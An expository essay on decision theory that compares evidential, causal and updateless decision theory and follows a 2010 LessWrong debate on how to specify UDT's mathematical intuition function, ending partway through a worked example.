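# Choosing a decision procedure by general criteria without building in the answer

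## Decision theories and the function that predicts consequences

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given what it believes and values. A decision procedure is a rule that takes what the agent knows and returns an action. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several procedures, which agree on most everyday choices but disagree about a small family of thought experiments. This makes it hard to argue for one over another, because a theorist who favours a procedure for picking the right action in a disputed case has already assumed which action is right.

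In 2010, contributors to the online forum LessWrong ran into a concrete version of this difficulty while discussing updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed there the year before. An agent that follows UDT relies on a function that predicts the consequences of each possible choice. Dai did not specify that function, so whoever builds the agent has to supply one and justify it.

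### Two ways of calculating expected utility

Most decision theories start from expected utility. The agent lists the states the world might be in and gives each combination of action and state a utility, which is a number for how much it values the result. For each action, it averages the utilities, weighting each by a probability. It then takes the action with the highest average.

The probabilities have to depend on the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that he should not study, because the effort is wasted if he will pass the exam anyway and also wasted if he will fail anyway. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. But a probability can depend on an action in more than one way, and Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* calls the choice between these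 ways the central question of the field.

Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability. An agent asks how likely each state S is, given the information that it performs action A:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S), summed over the states S

Here P(S | A) is the probability of S and A together, divided by the probability of A. Causal decision theory replaces it with the probability that S would obtain if the agent were to perform A, which theorists write as P(A > S):

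EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S), summed over the states S

Robert Stalnaker suggested this second formula in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version in 1978. Other causal theorists average over hypotheses about what causally depends on what, instead of using "if … were" conditionals, and get the same results in the cases below. Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that an option's merit depends on its evidential connections to outcomes on the evidential view, and on the agent's beliefs about its causal connections to outcomes on the causal view.

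The two formulas usually agree, because an action that causes a good result is also evidence of one. They can disagree when an action is evidence of something it does not influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads, though the first toss does not affect the second.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case where decision theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box that it knows contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). It also knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast its choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing.

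| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility equal dollars. Under the evidential formula, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. So the agent should take one box.

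In the causal formula, the choice cannot change a forecast that has already been made. Let p be the probability that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is. Nozick's point was that both lines of reasoning look valid, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates it. After more than fifty years of argument, people still disagree about which one to give up. People who one-box point out that they tend to leave with more money, and causal theorists answer that the problem is set up to reward irrationality.

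The conflict arises even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calculated that with these sums the evidential formula favours one-boxing whenever the agent estimates the predictor's average reliability at more than 0.5005.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the payoffs below, with the row player's listed first.

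| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

They then make the players identical deterministic agents who know they are copies. A causal reasoner treats the copy's choice as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the agent and its copy both defect and get 1 each. An evidential reasoner notes that the two choices must match, compares 2 for joint cooperation with 1 for joint defection, and cooperates. It would also cooperate with an imperfect copy that matches its choice nine times in ten, since cooperating is then worth 1.8 on the evidential formula and defecting 1.2.

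Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each player. In his version, a player may take $1,000, and receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other player declines to take theirs. The other player acts as the predictor, since one good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in a replica of their situation and watch. Lewis would have taken the $1,000 however alike the two players were, because the other player's choice does not depend causally on his own. Soares and Fallenstein hold that this is a mistake, because the causal calculation depends on imagining that one copy cooperates while the other defects, which is impossible.

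Game theory has a related concept that matters later. A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a choice for each player, without randomising, from which no player gains by changing alone. Suppose Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons, and win money only if they press the same one:

| | Bob presses 1 | Bob presses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses 1** | $100 each | nothing |
| **Alice presses 2** | nothing | $200 each |

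Both players pressing 2 is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would get nothing instead of $200. Both pressing 1 is also an equilibrium for the same reason, although it pays half as much. If they press different buttons, either could gain by switching, so neither of those combinations is an equilibrium. An equilibrium can therefore be a poor outcome that neither player can improve alone.

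The only pure equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to defect. If both cooperate, either player can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting alone. The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that cooperation between correlated players is not a Nash equilibrium and is considered irrational in standard game theory. The equilibrium test changes one player's choice and holds the other's fixed, just as the causal calculation does.

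### Agents that are programs

Both formulas have problems when the agent is a program and its situation is a larger program that runs it. A deterministic algorithm returns only one output, and Soares and Fallenstein observe that an accurate enough description of the situation gives every other output probability zero. A probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined, so the evidential formula gives no value for the actions the agent will not take, and the agent cannot compare them with the one it will take. The causal formula does give those actions values, but it calculates them by changing the agent's action in one place and leaving everything causally separate unchanged, including the output of the same algorithm running elsewhere.

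*Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post in which Dai introduced his proposal, starts instead from the question of what follows if the agent's algorithm, S, returns one output rather than another for a given input. Most immediately, every program that calls S on that input receives that output. Some programs never call S but contain different code that always gives the same answers, so their behaviour also depends logically on what S returns. Dai treats the physical world, too, as a program with S embedded in it.

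The agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements because it has limited time and cannot trace every consequence. "If this algorithm returns A, the world-program unfolds as E" is a claim about what certain code does, so it involves no more chance than a digit of π that nobody has calculated. But the agent still has to act on a degree of confidence in it.

If the algorithm returns B, then "this algorithm returns A" is a false mathematical statement, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies every statement. The agent therefore needs another way to distinguish what would follow from returning A from what would not. Dai described mathematical uncertainty as an open problem and assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that forms the necessary beliefs.

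### UDT1

Tyrrell McAllister wrote Dai's proposal out formally. As McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, presents it, the original version, UDT1, needs these ingredients:

- a set of inputs X that the algorithm might receive, covering everything it remembers and observes;
- a set of outputs Y that it might return;
- a set of execution histories E, each of them one complete way the world-program could unfold;
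- a utility function U, which assigns a number U(E) to each history;
- a mathematical intuition M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that history E occurs if the algorithm returns output Y on input X.

For any given X and Y, the values of M must be nonnegative and must add up to 1 across all the histories. (In the general version the agent may care about several world-programs at once, and E is then a sequence with one history for each.)

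The algorithm receives an input X. It goes through the candidate outputs one at a time, and for each Y it calculates

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over the histories E

It returns the Y with the highest total. Dai called even this use of expected utility a placeholder until we better understand how to act under mathematical uncertainty.

The algorithm is called "updateless" because it never discards the histories that its input seems to rule out. In one of Dai's examples, an agent starts with $100 and a fair coin is tossed. On heads, a predictor called Omega asks the agent for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that updated on this would refuse, since it has nothing left to gain. A UDT1 agent still counts the tails history. If M treats Omega's prediction as certain to be correct,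 returning "give" leaves the agent with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

The result depends on M, which has to estimate how Omega's prediction, the output of another program, varies with the agent's own output. On average, handing over the money costs $50, half of $100, and brings in $5,000 multiplied by the increase in the probability of a favourable prediction when the agent outputs "give". The agent therefore pays if M's estimate of that increase is above one percentage point and refuses if it is below.

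### UDT1.1

UDT1 chooses an output only for the input it has received. If the world-program runs the algorithm several times on different inputs, each run chooses separately and relies on M to predict what the others will do. In February 2010 Dai described a game in which two runs have to return different outputs, and he thought this approach could fail there. His corrected version is known as UDT1.1.

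A UDT1.1 agent evaluates whole maps from inputs to outputs. A map f specifies an output f(X) for every input X that might arrive, so with two inputs and two outputs there are four maps to consider. The mathematical intuition changes to suit: M(f, E) is now the probability that history E occurs if the algorithm implements the map f. Before taking any account of its input, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over the histories E

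for every map, and finds the best one. Only then does it look at the input X and return f(X). Other writers call such a map a policy. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing a policy is never worse than choosing an action in the light of what one has observed, because the agent can always adopt the policy of responding to its observations in the usual way.

With the correction, M no longer has to supply probabilities for what the other runs will return, because f already determines that. If the world-program only runs the algorithm and pays out according to the results, no guesswork remains. But a world-program may also contain a predictor, or another agent whose algorithm is merely similar, and M still has to supply probabilities for what they do.

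### What the formalism leaves open

Neither version specifies how M works. McAllister notes that Dai seems to have assumed that M has complete access to the world-program's source code, but that the formalism does not require this, since M only has to return probabilities.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, UDT1 can cooperate or defect depending on M, even though its rule for choosing an output stays the same. Suppose the world-program runs one algorithm twice on the same input, and U is the first player's payoff. If M assigns probability 1 to the two outputs matching, returning C leads to joint cooperation and returning D to joint defection. The expected payoffs are 2 for C and 1 for D, so UDT1 cooperates. If M instead assigns probability p to the second run cooperating, whatever the first run returns, the expected payoffs are 2p for C and 2p + 1 for D, as in the causal calculation,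 and UDT1 defects.

The M that leads to defection is flawed because it gives weight to histories in which a single deterministic algorithm returns two different outputs on the same input, which cannot happen. But the definition of UDT1 allows this M, since its values are nonnegative and add up to 1. The error is easy to spot only because the two runs are exactly alike. When the runs receive different inputs, or when the other player's program merely resembles the agent's, it is much less clear what a sound M would predict. Soares and Fallenstein discussed two partial attempts at an answer and concluded that no fully satisfactory one existed. Until there is one, the builder of a UDT agent has to choose M on other grounds.

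## An intuition chosen by hand and the charge of cheating

The game that led Dai to replace UDT1 with UDT1.1 also started an argument about how to choose M. Dai thought UDT1 could not solve the game, but Vladimir Nesov, who had devised the coin-toss case described above, disagreed. They debated this in 2010 in the comments under *UDT agents as deontologists*, a LessWrong post by McAllister. McAllister took Nesov's side and wrote down an M with which a UDT1 agent wins the game, but Nesov rejected this as "cheating".

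### A game for two runs of one algorithm

Dai set out the game in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. The world-program runs the agent's algorithm twice, on input 1 and on input 2. Each run returns A or B without communicating with the other. If the letters differ, each run gets $10. If they match, neither gets anything. The agent values the total, so there are four possible execution histories:

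| History | Run 1 returns | Run 2 returns | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | A | A | 0 |
| F | A | B | 20 |
| G | B | A | 20 |
| H | B | B | 0 |

UDT1.1 solves this easily. It compares the four maps from inputs to letters and finds that two are worth 20: A on input 1 with B on input 2, and the reverse. It needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the map that comes first alphabetically. Both runs then choose the same map but return different letters because they apply it to different inputs.

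In UDT1, run 1 only compares returning A with returning B, and it relies on M for what run 2 would do. *UDT1.01*, a later post on the history of the theory, quotes Dai explaining why he had expected this to work. He had assumed that choosing the best output for each input separately would somehow produce the best overall map, because UDT1 takes account of logical correlations. A logical correlation is a dependence between two runs that comes from their being the same or similar algorithms, not from physical influence. The two-run game looked like a counterexample to this assumption.

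*UDT1.01* treats the versions of an agent in different situations as players in one large game who all want the same thing. Even these players can end up in an equilibrium that is worse than another, like Alice and Bob both pressing button 1, and an agent that considers only its own move may stay there. The difficulty in Dai's game is slightly different. Its only pure equilibria, F and G, are both as good as possible, but the two runs have to aim for the same one.

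It would be useful if UDT1 could work without maps, because the number of maps grows very fast. Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two outputs. It could receive 1,024 different inputs, so there are 2^1,024 maps, a number with 309 digits, while UDT1 would compare only two outputs. McAllister also pointed out that if there are infinitely many maps, there may be no best one.

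### The dispute over symmetry

Dai argued that UDT1 has no reason to treat the two letters differently. Suppose that run 1 returning A would imply that run 2 returns B. By symmetry, run 1 returning B would imply that run 2 returns A, so both letters look worth 20. Suppose instead that run 1 returning A would imply that run 2 also returns A. Then run 1 returning B would imply that run 2 also returns B, and both letters look worth 0. Both runs face a tie in either case. If the algorithm breaks ties by letter, both runs return the same letter and the agent gets nothing.

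Probabilities do not help if they are symmetric too. Let q be the probability that the other run returns a different letter. If q is the same whichever letter a run considers, then

EU(A) = 20q and EU(B) = 20q

and the tie remains for every value of q.

Nesov replied that Dai was not entitled to assume symmetry. The algorithm returns only one letter on input 1, so only one of the statements "run 1 returns A" and "run 1 returns B" is true. The other is false and, in ordinary logic, implies every statement, so the two need not have symmetric consequences. An agent usually cannot prove which statement is false, so it has to assign probabilities to these implications, and Nesov saw no reason why those probabilities should be symmetric.

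Dai answered that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and he could see nothing in UDT1 that did. Nesov replied that 1 and 2 are different inputs. The values of M depend on what the agent can prove with limited resources, and small details of the program's code can affect that. On this view, the asymmetry is inside M, which the description of UDT1 does not specify.

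The definition of UDT1 partly supports Nesov, because M takes the input as one of its arguments and so can return different probabilities for input 1 and input 2. But M has to favour A on one input and B on the other, and the rules of the game give no reason to prefer either assignment. Swapping the labels of the two runs would not change the game. The choice therefore has to depend on something arbitrary, such as the fact that 1 comes before 2.

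UDT1.1 also needs an arbitrary rule to break its tie, but any consistent rule works because a single choice of map fixes both outputs. In UDT1, each run chooses separately, so an arbitrary feature of M has to lead the two runs to opposite choices. Nesov had shown that this was possible but had not described a specific M that does it.

### McAllister's example

McAllister tried to supply one, in the notation of his write-up of UDT1. He required M to give probability zero to any history that contradicts the output under consideration, a minimal standard that the formal definition does not include. For example, M(1, B, E) has to be 0, because run 1 returns A in history E.

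The definition and this standard together still allow many choices of M. McAllister set

M(1, A, F) = 1, M(1, B, H) = 1, M(2, A, E) = 1, M(2, B, F) = 1

and made every other value zero. Each expected utility is then just the utility of one history:

| Input | Output considered | History predicted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | F | 20 |
| 1 | B | H | 0 |
| 2 | A | E | 0 |
| 2 | B | F | 20 |

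Run 1 returns A and run 2 returns B. History F occurs and the agent gets 20.

This M treats the other run's output as fixed. Run 1 calculates as though run 2 will return B whatever happens, and run 2 calculates as though run 1 will return A. Both predictions are correct. The calculation has the same form as the causal one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it doesn't use the logical correlation that Dai had hoped would coordinate the two runs.

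McAllister thought that this M also dealt sensibly with the outputs the agent does not return. If someone made run 1 return B and changed nothing else, run 2 would still return B and the result would be history H, which is what M predicts for that output.

### The right action from an impossible prediction

An earlier version of McAllister's comment, which survives in the thread, has M(2, A, H) = 1 where the corrected version has M(2, A, E) = 1. This is a mistake because run 2 returns B in history H. The earlier M therefore implies that if run 2 returns A, it returns B, which is impossible. This violates the minimal standard McAllister set in the same comment.

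The mistake doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, because histories E and H both have utility 0. Run 2 still calculates 0 for A and 20 for B, so it returns B. Run 1 returns A, and the agent gets 20. Someone who watched only the agent's actions and winnings could not tell the impossible M from the corrected one.

The same thing can happen without any contradiction, because UDT1 uses M only to rank the outputs. Suppose M gives these probabilities that the two letters will differ:

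| Input | If the run returns A | If the run returns B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% |

Run 1 calculates 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 for A and 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 for B, so it returns A. Run 2 gets 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so it returns B. The agent wins the full 20, although its M gave winning a very low probability. Nesov suggested later in the thread that M could stay uncertain and still tilt the balance slightly, perhaps by enough to solve the game. A slight tilt is enough, so a win is poor evidence that the probabilities behind it were sound.

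### Nesov's objection

Nesov complained that McAllister had first chosen the winning outputs for the corrected M and then presented them as what mathematical intuition had provided from the start. McAllister replied that Dai had not explained where M comes from either. He said that he was offering an existence proof, and that how he had come up with this M was an open problem.

Nesov accepted neither defence. He distinguished between leaving an unexplained thing unspecified, as Dai had done, and giving it an arbitrary structure without explanation. He also denied that the origin of this M was an open problem, because McAllister had chosen it to reach the conclusion that both of them already believed.

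He added that the same method could "prove" almost anything. By adjusting M, a builder can make a UDT1 agent take any available action, so in any given situation the method can produce an agent that acts correctly or one that makes the worst possible choice.

Dai's game illustrates this. Suppose we keep McAllister's values for input 1, and for input 2 set M(2, A, G) = 1 and M(2, B, H) = 1. None of these predictions contradicts the output it is about, so the new M meets the minimal standard. Run 1 still calculates 20 for A and 0 for B, and run 2 now does too. Both return A, so history E occurs and the agent gets nothing. If McAllister's example showed that UDT1 handles the game correctly, this one would also show that UDT1 handles it as badly as possible.

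There is a general way to forge an M that makes the agent return a chosen output. The forged M predicts the best history in which the agent returns that output and, for every other output, the worst history in which the agent returns it. The chosen output then gets the highest expected utility, provided that its best history is better than the worst history of each alternative.

That proviso is a limit on Nesov's argument. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and nothing else in the world-program affects its utility. Every history in which it takes $5 is worse than every history in which it takes $10. An expected utility is an average, so it cannot rise above the best history or fall below the worst. No M that meets the minimal standard can make this agent take the $5. (The bare definition of UDT1 does not include that standard. Under it, M could predict that taking $5 leads to the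 history in which the agent takes $10, and the reverse, and the agent would then take the $5.)

The limit gives little protection in the cases that decision theorists argue about, because there the possible results of the two options overlap:

| Problem | Output | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| | both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
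| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate | 0 | 2 |
| | defect | 1 | 3 |
| Dai's game, either run | A | 0 | 20 |
| | B | 0 | 20 |

In each problem, the best result of either output is better than the worst result of the other. A builder who may choose M freely can therefore produce a one-boxer or a two-boxer, and a cooperator or a defector, without breaking the minimal standard. This overlap is also partly why the problems are hard. If every result of one output were better than every result of the other, the agent could choose without knowing how the rest of the world depends on its choice, and evidential and causal theorists would agree.

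### What the existence proof establishes

If Dai's argument was that no UDT1 agent can win the game, McAllister's example refutes it, because one winning UDT1 agent is enough, however its builder found it. The example meets the formal definition of UDT1 and the minimal standard without using UDT1.1, so the definition does not force the symmetry that Dai's argument depended on.

Dai's worry can also be read as a question about what to expect from UDT1, which the example does not settle. Sixteen intuitions, like McAllister's, meet the minimal standard and give probability 1 to a single history for each combination of input and output, because there are four combinations and two possible histories for each. If the algorithm breaks ties in favour of A, six of the resulting agents win and ten lose. All sixteen are UDT1 agents, and the theory does not specify which to build.

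McAllister could pick a winner because he had already worked out that the runs should return different letters. With that knowledge, he could have written a program that earned the same 20 by returning A on input 1 and B on input 2, without calculating anything.

Suppose the game changes so that the agent gets 20 if the letters match and 0 if they differ, but M stays as McAllister wrote it. Run 1 now calculates 0 for A, because M predicts F, and 20 for B, because M predicts H, so it returns B. Run 2 calculates 20 for A and 0 for B, so it returns A. The letters differ and the agent gets nothing. McAllister never offered this M for any other game, so the failure does not count against his existence proof. It does show that his M recorded the solution to one game, and that this solution had been found elsewhere.

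In *UDT agents as deontologists*, McAllister had argued that a builder who will receive whatever utility an agent earns can do no better than to program it to follow UDT. This advice is incomplete if "follow UDT" covers both agents that win and agents that lose. In the exchange with Nesov, McAllister suggested that the real task was to find a formal decision theory that explains why a builder would choose one of the successful agents. Nesov at first said "not quite", because he regarded UDT as a problem for science rather than engineering. Nobody yet understood what mathematical intuition was supposed to be, and he expected further study to show that some of the existing designs were incorrect. But he accepted a reworded version, in which a full solution would oblige the builder to choose a correct agent.

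Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed later, has the same gap as UDT. In this theory, an agent considers what would happen if the mathematical function that determines its choice had a different output. Wolfgang Schwarz objected that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under such an impossible supposition. Nesov's charge also applies to anyone who fills in those probabilities by hand with a preferred action in mind.

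Nesov wanted a reason for M to have the values it has, other than that they lead to the right letters. He and McAllister did not disagree about whether UDT1 could solve the game. Nesov expected each run to be able to choose its own output, treating the other run as part of its environment, although he admitted that it was far from clear how a run that had received one input could control a run that had received another.

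Such a reason might come from the false prediction made under the losing M constructed above, where runs 1 and 2 each calculate that returning A will earn 20 but get nothing. Under McAllister's M, both runs calculate 20 and get it. A builder could reject the losing M for its false prediction without first deciding which letters the runs should return. McAllister developed this idea into three criteria for M in the next reply to Nesov.

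## Three criteria that leave only winning intuitions

Nesov had accused McAllister of choosing M because it led to a conclusion they both already believed. In a further comment under *UDT agents as deontologists*, McAllister tried to reach a winning M without relying on that conclusion. He listed conditions that seemed reasonable for any M in Dai's game, none of which specifies which letters the runs should return or how much the agent should earn. He then worked through the possibilities and found that every M meeting all the conditions wins.

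### The conditions

Two of the conditions were already in place. McAllister's write-up requires the values of M to be nonnegative and add up to 1, and the minimal standard requires M to give probability zero to any history that contradicts the output under consideration.

McAllister now added three criteria:

- Binary: for each input and output, M gives probability 1 to one history and 0 to all the others.
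- Accuracy: if a run expects a certain utility from the output it returns, the agent really gets that utility.
- Counterfactual accuracy: if outside interference changed the algorithm's output on one input and left everything else as it was, the result would be the history that M predicts for the changed output.

He called this kind of interference "surgery". To apply the third criterion, we first work out what the algorithm really returns, say Y₁ on input 1 and Y₂ on input 2. Then we change only the output of run 1, so that it returns Y₁′ while run 2 still returns Y₂. If E′ is the history with those two outputs, M(1, Y₁′, E′) has to equal 1. The same test applies to a change in run 2.

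The M that McAllister wrote by hand passes this test. He had already checked it for a change in run 1. If surgery made run 2 return A instead of B, both runs would return A. That is history E, and M(2, A, E) is 1.

Accuracy therefore covers the outputs that the runs return, and counterfactual accuracy covers the rest. Accuracy compares utilities, not histories, but this makes no difference in Dai's game. Once we fix a run's letter, only two histories remain, one worth 20 and the other worth 0, so an M that predicts the right utility also predicts the right history. In a game where several histories had the same utility, an M could meet the accuracy criterion and still predict the wrong history.

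### Sixteen possible functions

M has sixteen values in this game, because there are two inputs, two outputs and four histories. The minimal standard sets half of them to zero:

| | E (A, A) | F (A, B) | G (B, A) | H (B, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 returns A | ? | ? | 0 | 0 |
| Run 1 returns B | 0 | 0 | ? | ? |
| Run 2 returns A | ? | 0 | ? | 0 |
| Run 2 returns B | 0 | ? | 0 | ? |

Each of the four rows has two open values, which must add up to 1. Without the binary criterion, the first could be any number from 0 to 1, so infinitely many functions would be possible. The binary criterion leaves two possibilities in each row, so sixteen functions remain. Without the minimal standard, the binary criterion would allow any of four histories in each row, for a total of 256 functions.

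Each row now amounts to a prediction about the other run: if this run returns this letter, the other run returns A, or it returns B. Taking a run's two rows together, there are four possible patterns:

| Prediction about the other run | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Letter returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always A" | 0 | 20 | B |
| "Always B" | 20 | 0 | A |
| "Same letter as mine" | 0 | 0 | tie |
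| "Opposite letter to mine" | 20 | 20 | tie |

Each run has four possible patterns, so there are again sixteen functions. McAllister's handwritten M has "always B" for run 1 and "always A" for run 2. The losing M used earlier to illustrate Nesov's objection has "always B" for both.

### McAllister's elimination

McAllister started with the two rows for run 1 and used the criteria to fill in the rest, instead of going through all sixteen.

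If run 1 returns A, M predicts either F (Case I) or E (Case II). If run 1 returns B, M predicts either H (Case A) or G (Case B). Combining these gives four cases. In two of them, both letters have the same expected utility for run 1, so McAllister split each by whether the tie-breaker picks A (i) or B (ii), making six cases in all.

Case I A illustrates the argument. In run 1, the agent expects 20 from A, because M predicts F, and 0 from B, because M predicts H, so it returns A. Returning A in run 2 would then lead to E, and returning B would lead to F, so McAllister set M(2, A, E) and M(2, B, F) to 1. He did not need to know which letter run 2 would return, because accuracy requires a correct prediction for that letter and counterfactual accuracy requires one for the other. In run 2, the agent now expects 0 from A and 20 from B, so it returns B. It earns 20, and every prediction is correct.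 This is McAllister's original M, but he has now reached it without first choosing the letters.

He completed the other five cases in the same way:

| Case | Run 1 predicts for A | Run 1 predicts for B | Letters returned by runs 1 and 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I A | F | H | A, B | meets all the criteria |
| I B i | F | G | A, B | fails counterfactual accuracy |
| I B ii | F | G | B, A | fails counterfactual accuracy |
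| II A i | E | H | A, B | fails accuracy |
| II A ii | E | H | B, A | fails accuracy |
| II B | E | G | B, A | meets all the criteria |

In Case I B i, M predicts that G would follow if run 1 returned B. But run 2 returns B, so surgery on run 1 would lead to H. Case I B ii contains a similar mistake about what would happen if run 1 returned A. In both versions of Case II A, the expected payoff in run 1 for the letter it returns is 0, but the agent gets 20. That leaves Case I A and its mirror image, Case II B, where run 1 returns B and run 2 returns A.

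The agent earns 20 in all six of McAllister's cases, including the four he rejected. He concluded that every case leads to an M that either wins or is ineligible, but he had already eliminated the losing functions when he filled in the rows for run 2 to agree with what run 1 returns.

That step is enough to prove the result. Suppose run 2 predicts run 1's letter correctly, whichever letter it considers returning itself. It then expects 20 from the letter that differs from run 1's and 0 from the letter that matches. It returns the one that differs, and the agent wins. It does not matter if one of run 1's own two predictions is wrong, as happens in the four cases that McAllister rejected. So if accuracy and counterfactual accuracy applied only to run 2, they would already leave nothing but winners, and applying them to run 1 as well only removes some of these. (When both runs meet them, each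 is making its best reply to what the other really does, which is the condition for a pure Nash equilibrium.)

### What each criterion removes

McAllister's shortcut skips every function in which run 2 is wrong about run 1, so it does not show the separate effects of accuracy and counterfactual accuracy. The table below shows them with a full count, which he did not give, and assumes that every tie goes to A. Each cell gives the result for the agent and the criteria that the function meets besides being binary.

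| | Run 2: "always A" | Run 2: "always B" | Run 2: "same" | Run 2: "opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: "always A" | loses; neither | wins; both | wins; counterfactual accuracy | wins; accuracy |
| Run 1: "always B" | wins; both | loses; neither | loses; neither | loses; neither |
| Run 1: "same" | wins; counterfactual accuracy | loses; neither | loses; accuracy | loses; neither |
| Run 1: "opposite" | wins; accuracy | loses; neither | loses; neither | loses; counterfactual accuracy |

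Eight of the ten losers fail both criteria. The remaining two each pass one of them:

| Criteria imposed, besides binary | Functions left | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Counterfactual accuracy | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The losing function that passes accuracy is the one in which each run predicts that the other will return the same letter. Both runs predict 0 from either letter, so the tie-breaker sends both to A. The agent then gets 0 as predicted, so comparing the predictions only with what really happens reveals no error. The function fails counterfactual accuracy because if surgery made run 1 return B, run 2 would still return A and the agent would get 20, whereas M predicts 0.

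Counterfactual accuracy has the opposite weakness. It allows the function in which each run predicts that the other will return the opposite letter. Both runs expect 20 from either letter, and the tie-breaker again sends both to A. M predicts that if run 1 returned B, run 2 would return A, and this is what would happen under surgery. But M also predicts 20 for A, the letter run 1 does return, and the agent gets nothing because both runs return A. Accuracy removes this function because that prediction is false.

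These two losing intuitions correspond to the two suppositions in Dai's symmetry argument, that the runs' letters must match or that they must differ. McAllister's criteria give a more specific reason than Nesov's for rejecting each supposition, since each leads to a false prediction. But the prediction from matching letters is false only if the right way to decide what would have happened is surgery, which changes one run and holds the other fixed. Someone who thought the two runs could not differ would not accept that test.

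The criteria also remove four of the six winners. In one of them, run 1 predicts "opposite" and run 2 predicts "always A". The tie-breaker makes run 1 return A, run 2 correctly predicts this and returns B, and the agent gets 20. But M's prediction of what would happen if run 1 returned B is wrong, so counterfactual accuracy excludes M. A theorist who only wanted to keep the functions that win would have no reason to discard this one. McAllister's criteria judge a function by whether its predictions are correct, although a criterion can still presuppose an answer in less obvious ways.

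The tie-breaking rule affects some of these results. If all ties went to B, the numbers would stay the same with the letters swapped. If ties instead went to A in run 1 and B in run 2, the two losers just described would win, because their runs would no longer match. Accuracy alone would then leave five functions, all winning, and so would counterfactual accuracy alone. But such a rule already distinguishes the runs, which is the difficult part of the game. The two functions that meet all the criteria are the same under every tie-breaking rule, since neither ever produces a tie.

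### The objection to certainty

Nesov did not accept the binary criterion. The criteria leave two functions, and he asked which one the agent would have. If neither is better, he saw no reason to prefer them to an M that is uncertain between the possible outcomes. People analysing the game cannot tell which of the two predictions is right, and he argued that the agent can't either. He later added that M could be completely certain only if it had logically deduced what would happen, and he did not see how it could do this from the description of the game.

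The most obvious uncertain M gives probability 0.5 to each letter the other run might return, whatever letter this run returns. The expected utilities are then

EU(A) = 0.5 × 20 = 10 and EU(B) = 0.5 × 20 = 10

on both inputs. Both runs face a tie, the shared tie-breaker gives them the same letter, and the agent gets nothing.

This M looks neutral, but it is badly wrong about the agent's chances. It gives a probability of one half to the letters differing, when two deterministic runs with a shared tie-breaker are certain to match. (It would be right about two runs that each tossed a coin. Those would differ half the time and earn 10 on average.)

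More computation does not necessarily help. Suppose M works out that run 1 faces a tie and will therefore return A. Run 2 should then return B. But M can work out the same thing about run 2, so run 1 should return B as well. If M reasons one step further, both runs switch back to A. They keep matching as long as M reasons the same number of steps about each.

The slight tilt that Nesov suggested would break each run's tie. Let e be the size of the tilt, so that a run gives probability 0.5 + e to the other run returning B, whichever letter it returns itself. Then

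EU(A) = 20 × (0.5 + e) = 10 + 20e

EU(B) = 20 × (0.5 − e) = 10 − 20e

and the run returns A if e is positive and B if it is negative. A tilt of 0.01 makes the two values 10.2 and 9.8, which is enough to settle the choice. But each run has its own tilt, and the agent wins only if the two fit together:

| Tilt of run 1 | Tilt of run 2 | Letters | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | −0.01 | A, B | 20 |
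| −0.01 | +0.01 | B, A | 20 |
| +0.01 | +0.01 | A, A | 0 |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | B, B | 0 |

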